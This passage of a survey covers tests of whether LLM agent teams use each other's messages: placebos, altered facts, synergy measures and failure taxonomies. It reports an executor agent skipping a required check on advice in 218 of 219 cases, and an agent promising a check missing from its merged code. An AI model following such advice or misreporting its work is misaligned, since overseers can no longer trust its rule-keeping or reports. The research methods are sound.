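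The real symbols hardly affected the listeners either. In 89% of the smallest games, changing the symbol made almost no difference to the listener's choice. The agents could already predict each other fairly well from the payoffs, so the symbols gave them little new information.

A language-model agent also writes its messages and chooses its actions with one set of weights. If a planner says it will go north and then does, that is evidence only of signalling. To test for listening, a researcher has to change the message and see whether the other agent acts differently.

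### Silence, placebos and altered facts

The cleanest way to change a message is to run the sender once, save its message, and give the listener different versions of it. The task, the listener's prompt and the sender's work stay the same.

The simplest test removes the message, as when CCPO tests the Solver without the Thinker. Lowe and colleagues warn that a drop in performance can be misleading, because a network may fail on any input unlike those it trained on, even if the missing message held nothing useful. They recommend training a second team from scratch without a communication channel.

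**Placebo.** The listener gets a message in the usual format that is irrelevant to its task, often one written for another task. How much better the listener performs with the real message than with the placebo measures the value of the content. A placebo can contain the right answer by chance, so *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test that swaps messages only between questions with different answers. But such a placebo may mislead the listener, which is a reason to run the silent version as well.

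In an altered-fact test, the researcher changes one fact in a message and predicts which decision the receiving agent should then make. This is the most specific test of whether the agent uses the message's content, because any change might confuse an agent and make it do worse, but a confused agent is unlikely to make the predicted choice.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) applied all three kinds of change to one set of tasks. An executor must carry out an office procedure, such as a payment, that the rules allow only after a certain check. The executor doesn't know how to look up what the check requires, so another agent sends it a message explaining how. Zhu saved each message before testing the versions.

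| Message the executor received | Completed the task within the rules |
|---|---|
| Real message | 88.7% |
| No message | 14.6% |
| Neutral placebo | 22.1% |
| Wrong lookup instructions | 0.4% |

This is a clear case of listening, and the message also helped. But Zhu designed the tasks to need the message, and used only 12 tasks, each run five times with each of four models. The models had not been trained as a team, so the result shows that the tests can detect useful communication.

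### Listening to bad advice

In most of Zhu's tasks, the executor already had a safe option and didn't need the message. Compared with silence, real messages from a team of four raised the success rate from 55.9% to 96.5% where the procedure was allowed, and the rate of rule violations from 1.0% to 21.4% where it wasn't. Placebo messages led to violations in 5.0% of cases, so most of the increase in violations came from the content of the real messages.

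The executor was following advice. In a later run, 219 messages recommended acting without the check, and the executor broke the rules in 218 of those cases. When neutral messages replaced them, it broke the rules in 21. Zhu also reran 192 cases with identical prompts, and the executor's choice changed in 14 of them. A few changed decisions could therefore be chance, so an altered-fact test needs repeated runs.

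In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a message from one agent leads another to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have been right. Across five models and five benchmarks, this happened to 297 of 2,667 otherwise correct answers (11%), and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. In 77 of the 82 such errors they examined, the receiving agent had adopted the sender's wrong answer.

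Listeners could also change an answer because they saw the question a second time, so Gong and colleagues gave another group of listeners an extra model call but no message. On a set of database questions, GPT-4o mini went from right to wrong on 2 questions with the extra call alone and on 17 when it saw the message. They also rewrote messages to reach the opposite conclusion. In all 11 combinations they tested, accuracy fell when they made a right message wrong and rose when they made a wrong message right.

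These rewrites also changed much of the reasoning. When Gong and colleagues edited only the final answer and one sentence stating it, the effect was statistically significant in four of nine combinations. The listeners evidently responded to the supporting argument as well as the conclusion. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) separates the two by sending a listener either the facts and reasoning or just the suggested answer.

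### When the placebo beat the real discussion

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a placebo test in which the evidence was divided among agents. Five copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Six further criteria favoured the right candidate, and each agent saw two of them. In the placebo version, a program replaced every message with one from a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's length in characters.

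| Method | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 5 agents, no discussion | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 answers, no discussion | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Real discussion | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Discussion with messages from other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | none |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

The real discussion did worse than guessing, although it beat the low-compute vote and, in a comparison added later, a vote that used nearly the same amount of compute. Beating these votes doesn't show that the team pooled its evidence. Each agent's partial view favours the decoy, so adding voters makes the decoy more likely to win, and a method can beat the vote just by disrupting the agents' agreement on the decoy.

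The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. When an agent and its four partners all favoured the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time after real messages and 63% of the time after placebos. The real messages influenced the agents, but they reinforced a shared mistake. Every agent mentioned all its private criteria in only 6% of the questions.

The placebo's 6.5-point lead does not cleanly measure the harm, because the placebo runs used 48% more tokens. The same four names also appeared in every question, so a message from another question could still recommend one of the candidates.

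Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used the same placebo on MMLU-Pro, where every agent sees the whole question. Debate scored 56.7% with real messages and 55.0% with irrelevant ones, so the content of the messages made little difference to the score.

### How much of a gain survives a placebo

Some recent teams exchange internal vectors, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. People can't read these messages, so tampering with them is one of the few ways to find out whether they matter. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, split the effect of such messages in two:

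real message − no message = (placebo − no message) + (real message − placebo)

The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message of that kind, and the second is the effect of relevant content. The placebos came from other problems in the same test. The table gives the effects in percentage points for untrained Qwen3 models.

| Model and test | Total effect | Survives the placebo | Relevant content |
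|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, GSM8K | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| 8 billion, GSM8K | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| 4 billion, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| 8 billion, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

More than half of the 15-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem. In the first row, the total effect is close to zero because the benefit of the message's content roughly cancels the harm of receiving a message at all. The MATH-500 figures come from only 60 and 40 problems, and the smallest content effect there could easily be due to chance.

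Zhang and Emu also had the receiver generate a message for itself, with the same amount of computation, to test whether the content has to come from another agent. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, although that difference is also uncertain. The relevant content helped there, but it apparently didn't have to come from a second agent.

### Tests on trained teams

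In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a receiver to use such vectors. A sender plans a household task in ALFWorld, and the receiver carries it out. The receiver learned by imitating correct solutions, not from rewards. The table gives success rates in percent on the kinds of task used in training.

| Receiver | Real message | No message | Another task's message | Random noise | Separate agent without plans |
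|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.5 | 62.1 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 61.2 | 50.5 | 53.6 | 57.4 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.7 | 63.6 | 65.0 | 61.4 | 67.2 |

Every receiver scored highest with the real message, and replacing it with a message from another task lowered scores by 6 to 9 points. This is evidence that receivers use the message's content, but Du and colleagues partly trained for that result, since their training objective rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message and to one from another task.

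The last column shows why Lowe and colleagues distrust silencing. Removing the message lowered scores by 7 to 11 points, but the receiver scored only 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than an agent that works without plans. The rest of the drop may come from disrupting a receiver that was trained with messages. On unfamiliar tasks, the smallest receiver did about as well with random noise (57.2%) as with the real message (57.5%).

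There is less evidence about language-model teams trained by reward. CCPO's test only silences the Thinker, and nobody seems to have published the full set of message tests on such a team. These tests need new runs but no new training, except to train the second team that Lowe and colleagues recommend. A researcher studying the Plan-Path team could give the trained planner a program and output from another grid, or change one move in the printed route to see whether the planner copies the error or corrects it.

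### An invented team, tested in every way

Suppose a scout knows which one of a city's four bridges is open, and a driver who sees a map but not the closures has to plan a route across it. The two agents train together and succeed 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The team and all its scores are invented.

The 90% could have at least three explanations. The driver may use the scout's reports. Or the training maps may have a flaw, such as the open bridge always being the one nearest the depot, so that the driver has learned this pattern and ignores the reports. Or the driver may rely on the pattern but fail when its prompt contains no report.

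| Test | Driver uses the reports | Driver uses the pattern | Driver uses the pattern but expects a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Trained apart, then combined | 25% | 88% | 88% |
| Roles exchanged | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| No report | 25% | 90% | 40% |
| Report about another city | 26% | 90% | 89% |
| Report names a wrong bridge: share of routes that use it | 88% | 3% | 3% |

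Swapping the roles gives the same result in all three cases, because a scout that has never planned a route fails as a driver whether or not the original driver read its reports. Silencing the scout makes the third driver appear to depend on it, but the placebo shows that this driver doesn't. The placebo comes from a city whose bridges have different names, so it can't accidentally direct the driver to one of the four.

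The first column shows results that would support collaboration. The driver succeeds far more often with the real report than by guessing, does no better than guessing with no report or an irrelevant one, and changes its route to match when the report names a different bridge. All three results are needed, since a driver that obeyed a usually wrong scout would also follow the altered report. Extra computing can't explain the gain here, because the driver couldn't work out which bridge is open however long it thought. If the map contained real clues, the team would still need a comparison using the same amount of computing. Cross-play would be needed to find out whether the driver could work with another scout.

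Real results would probably be less clear-cut. If the driver succeeded 60% of the time with no report and 75% of the time with a report about another city, then only 15 points of the 30-point drop from removing the report would be due to losing the scout's information. The other 15 would be due to receiving no report at all.

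## Measuring coordination from records of behaviour

Tampering with messages requires running the team again, but a researcher can also study the records of an earlier run. The researcher can search them for statistical patterns in what the agents did, or read what the agents wrote to each other. Neither method changes anything in the team, so it is hard to tell why the agents' behaviour fits together.

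### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried the statistical approach on a guessing game in which agents can't message each other. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

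Suppose the target is 84 and every agent uses binary search, guessing the middle of the remaining range. All ten guess 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. They then guess 12 (120, too high), 6 (60, too low) and 9 (90, too high). Soon they are all switching between 8 and 9, and the total jumps between 80 and 90. To reach 84, six agents have to guess 8 while four guess 9, so the agents must behave differently.

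Riedl gave GPT-4.1 agents one of three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The plain prompt explains the game and recommends binary search. The second adds a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third also tells the agents to think about what the others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group. One agent with this prompt explained that "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

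The game divides control of the total between agents, so it can't show that a team is better than one agent. A single agent that set all ten numbers could search the totals from 0 to 500 directly and would need at most nine tries. Riedl does not claim that teams have an advantage in this game.

### Splitting a prediction into parts

The method starts from mutual information over time, which is how much the agents' guesses in one round reduce uncertainty about the next round. For two agents A and B and a later outcome Y, it splits this information into four parts:

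I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. The table shows a pure case of each, in bits of information about an outcome with two equally likely values.

| What determines the outcome | From A alone | From B alone | From both | Kind |
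|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's guess, which B always matches | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| A's guess, which is unrelated to B's | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
| Whether two unrelated guesses differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

The last case occurs in a two-agent version of the game with a target of 17 if each agent picks 8 or 9 at random.

| A | B | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 16 | Miss |
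| 8 | 9 | 17 | Hit |
| 9 | 8 | 17 | Hit |
| 9 | 9 | 18 | Miss |

Someone who sees only A's guess or only B's still gives the pair a 50% chance of a hit, but seeing both reveals the result. The two guesses together therefore provide one bit of synergy about success.

But these agents are choosing at random, not coordinating. If they did coordinate, with A always guessing 8 and B always guessing 9, they would hit every time. The result would never vary, so there would be no uncertainty to reduce and the synergy would be zero. Synergy measures how the outcome depends on variation in the agents' behaviour, which is different from how well they work together.

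Mixed cases also need a convention, because the records supply only three quantities (the information from A, from B and from both) and the formula has four unknowns. Suppose the outcome is whether the total in this example is too high, which happens only when both agents guess 9. Each guess alone carries 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, and the two together carry 0.81. One common rule counts the smaller of the two individual amounts as redundant, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) use another definition for the same case and get 0.31 bits of synergy. They say that no single definition is best for every purpose.

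### Three measurements and two kinds of shuffling

Riedl first records whether each agent's guess was high or low relative to an equal share of the target, and then calculates three quantities.

The first is the synergy between two agents' current guesses and the same two agents' next guesses. Riedl computes it for all 45 pairs in a group and takes the median. The second uses the group's error, meaning the total minus the target:

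information that the current error carries about the next error − sum of the information that each agent's guess carries about the next error

A positive score suggests that the whole group predicts its own future better than its members do separately. A negative score doesn't mean much, because the formula subtracts the same information once for every agent that carries it. If ten agents always move together and each carries the same bit of information about the next error, the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

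The third quantity is how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the next error. Subtracting the amount that the most informative pair reveals shows whether the third agent adds any information.

Short records produce high values by chance. Two agents that guess at random will appear to carry about 0.32 bits of information about their own next guesses after 20 rounds, and 0.03 bits after 200, by a standard approximation. Riedl therefore compares values from the real records with values from shuffled records, which have the same bias.

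- **Shuffling agents.** Within each round, the program hands the guesses to different agents at random. The total stays the same, so any difference from the real record comes from which agent guessed what.
- **Shuffling rounds.** The program cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and puts the blocks in random order.

According to the appendix, Riedl's second shuffle moves all the agents' guesses together, so it mostly destroys the order of the rounds, although Riedl presents it as a way to break the alignment between agents. Losing that order also removes the effects of each agent's own habits and its reactions to the feedback. If a real record scores higher than this control, earlier rounds help to predict later ones, but the agents may still be ignoring each other.

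### What the groups did

With GPT-4.1, the three prompts led to similar success rates, but the statistics differed more. The pairwise test found significant synergy in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and only 18% with the instruction to consider others. On the group-error test, about 3.5% of groups were individually significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined result for all groups was still highly significant, as can happen when many groups lean slightly the same way. The typical score was also above zero with every prompt, but the median was only about 0.07 bits after Riedl removed steady trends over time.

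The instruction to consider others had its clearest effect on the third quantity. Three agents' guesses reliably predicted the next error only in groups given this instruction, and the third agent added nothing to the best pair. Consistent differences between agents, such as one usually guessing lower than another, were also most common in these groups. Riedl concludes that these agents combined different roles with a shared goal. The prompt had told them to consider each other's roles and complement the group, so they were at least partly following instructions.

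Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table gives the share of groups that found the target.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas, considering others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Groups using the smallest model mostly failed, swinging between too high and too low. When 8 was too low and 9 too high, some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles about a whole number between the two, without realizing that the others had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess after reconsidering more than once. In three of the four models, groups told to consider others did worse than groups given only personas.

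### When synergy means little

Synergy can appear without any benefit. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents failed at least 86% of the time, but the pairwise test still detected synergy in the groups taken together, and in most groups the agents differed consistently from one another.

With GPT-4.1, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). A game ends when the group succeeds, so failing groups leave longer records and have more time to develop patterns. To limit this bias, Riedl used only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of groups that had finished by then. A further analysis tested whether the instruction to consider others improved success by raising synergy, and gave p = 0.053, with an interval that reaches zero.

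Agents' responses to a shared signal can also look like coordination. Suppose two agents each choose 8 or 10 at random and the target is 19, so their total is too high if both choose 10 and too low otherwise. After "too high", both choose 8, and after "too low", each chooses at random again. Neither agent considers the other. But their current guesses together carry 0.38 bits about their next guesses, and each alone carries 0.11, which leaves 0.27 bits of synergy under the rule above. The synergy arises because both agents react to feedback that depends on both guesses.

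As a safeguard, Riedl simulates agents that do a plain binary search without considering anyone else, and subtracts their behaviour from the real records. The choice of correction matters a great deal. The table gives the p-values for pairwise synergy when Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two.

| Correction | Plain | Personas | Personas, considering others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove steady trends over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
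| Remove simulated binary search | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The first correction shows synergy only with the first two prompts, and the second correction shows it only with the third. Riedl trusts the second more because it removes what independent agents would do anyway, and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. This is reasonable, but binary search is only one of many ways to play without coordinating, and a result that reverses with the choice of correction is weak evidence.

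Riedl and Rosas raise similar problems in later work. They advise researchers to rule out shared cues, persistent habits and bias from short records before claiming synergy. They add that synergy is what remains after subtracting several estimates, so the errors in those estimates accumulate. They also warn that synergy in the records doesn't establish a cause. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the experiment can show that a prompt changed the statistics, but not that this change helped the group.

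*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) also notes that mutual information in general can't distinguish direct interaction from a common input, and it uses independent inputs as a control. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) points out that Riedl's agents know they belong to a group and are asked to help it. The game therefore doesn't test whether agents start to coordinate without being told to.

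### A list of ways teams fail

Transcripts contain promises, questions and reasons that a table of guesses leaves out. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, classifies what goes wrong in them into 14 faults. To build it, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025) had experts read 150 transcripts from existing team systems and describe the faults they found. The researchers then refined the definitions until different readers applied them consistently.

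The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two annotators each mark a fault in 15% of conversations. They would agree 74.5% of the time by chance, so if they actually agree 94% of the time, kappa is

(0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.76.

Cemri and colleagues then had a language model label more than 1,600 records from seven systems. Its agreement with the human annotators was 0.77. The table gives each category's share of all faults and the most common fault in each category.

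| Category | Share | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking it incorrectly (9.1%) |

A single agent can also commit most of these faults, such as repeating a step, checking its work badly or acting against its own reasoning. The misalignment category accounts for only about 19% of the total if acting against one's own reasoning is excluded. Withholding information and ignoring a partner make up less than 3%. This supports the view that many teams fail for reasons that aren't specific to teams, though the shares depend on which systems and tasks the researchers chose.

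The MAST list also reflects the systems it came from, which *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes had a shared workspace and a central coordinator. Some faults on the list, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Teams of such agents also have faults that MAST omits, such as failing to discover that an agent has a useful ability. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that settled near the midpoint of their estimates while trying to agree, a failure that fits no single MAST entry.

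### What a model can judge from a transcript

A kappa of 0.77 is good overall, but a judge with that score can still make large errors on rare faults. Suppose 2 of 100 conversations contain a fault, and the judge catches both but also wrongly flags 3% of the other 98. It then reports about five cases, of which three are false. Errors of this size matter when a study reports small changes, such as the drop of a few points in some faults after CoSIR training. If training also changes how agents write, the judge's error rate may change too.

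Even a correct label doesn't show that the fault affected the result. Cemri and colleagues found faults in successful runs too, so a team can repeat a step or skip a check and still get the right answer. To find out whether a fault mattered, a researcher would have to correct it and rerun the rest of the task.

A judge that reads only the conversation also can't check claims about the outside world. The CooperBench agent promised a check that was missing from the merged code, but from the transcript alone, the agent would seem to have kept its promise.

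Counting friendly or responsive messages is even less reliable. An agent may reply "Good point, I'll change that" when its partner is wrong, or may reply that way and then change nothing. A count of responses could give a very high score to another of the forecasting cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, in which agents criticized each other's estimates and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

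### 7,500 discussions that converged

In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five different models labelled online comments. Each model suggested a short label for the comment's theme, read summaries of what the others had written, revised its label over one to five rounds and then gave a final version.

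The labels generally became more alike. With five models and the first of five prompts, the average overlap in wording rose from 0.62 in one-round discussions to 0.71 in five-round ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. But with two models and the same prompt, it fell from 0.77 to 0.69. The agents also used more words like "clearly" and fewer like "possibly", which Parfenova and colleagues treat as a sign of expressed confidence rather than true certainty.

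None of these measures shows that the labels got better. Parfenova and colleagues didn't score them against correct answers, and they had deliberately chosen comments on which human annotators disagreed. Two of their examples show the problem:

| First suggestions included | Final label from every agent | Change in overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "Misguided Compassion", "Criticizing Enabling Culture" | "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique" | +0.61 |
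| "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes", "Gendered Representation in Mining Media" | "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media" | +0.45 |

Parfenova and colleagues consider the first result a loss of nuance and the second an improvement. The overlap rose more in the discussion they thought had gone badly.

They also estimated how much the models influenced each other by comparing each model's label with the others' labels from the previous round. Two models that describe the same comment will often use similar words even if neither has read the other's label, so this measure has the same weakness as Riedl's game with shared feedback. They don't report a control in which each model revised its label without seeing the others', which would show how much of the similarity came from the discussion. Even with that control, they would need an independent measure of quality, such as blind ratings by experts,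 to show that discussion improved the labels.
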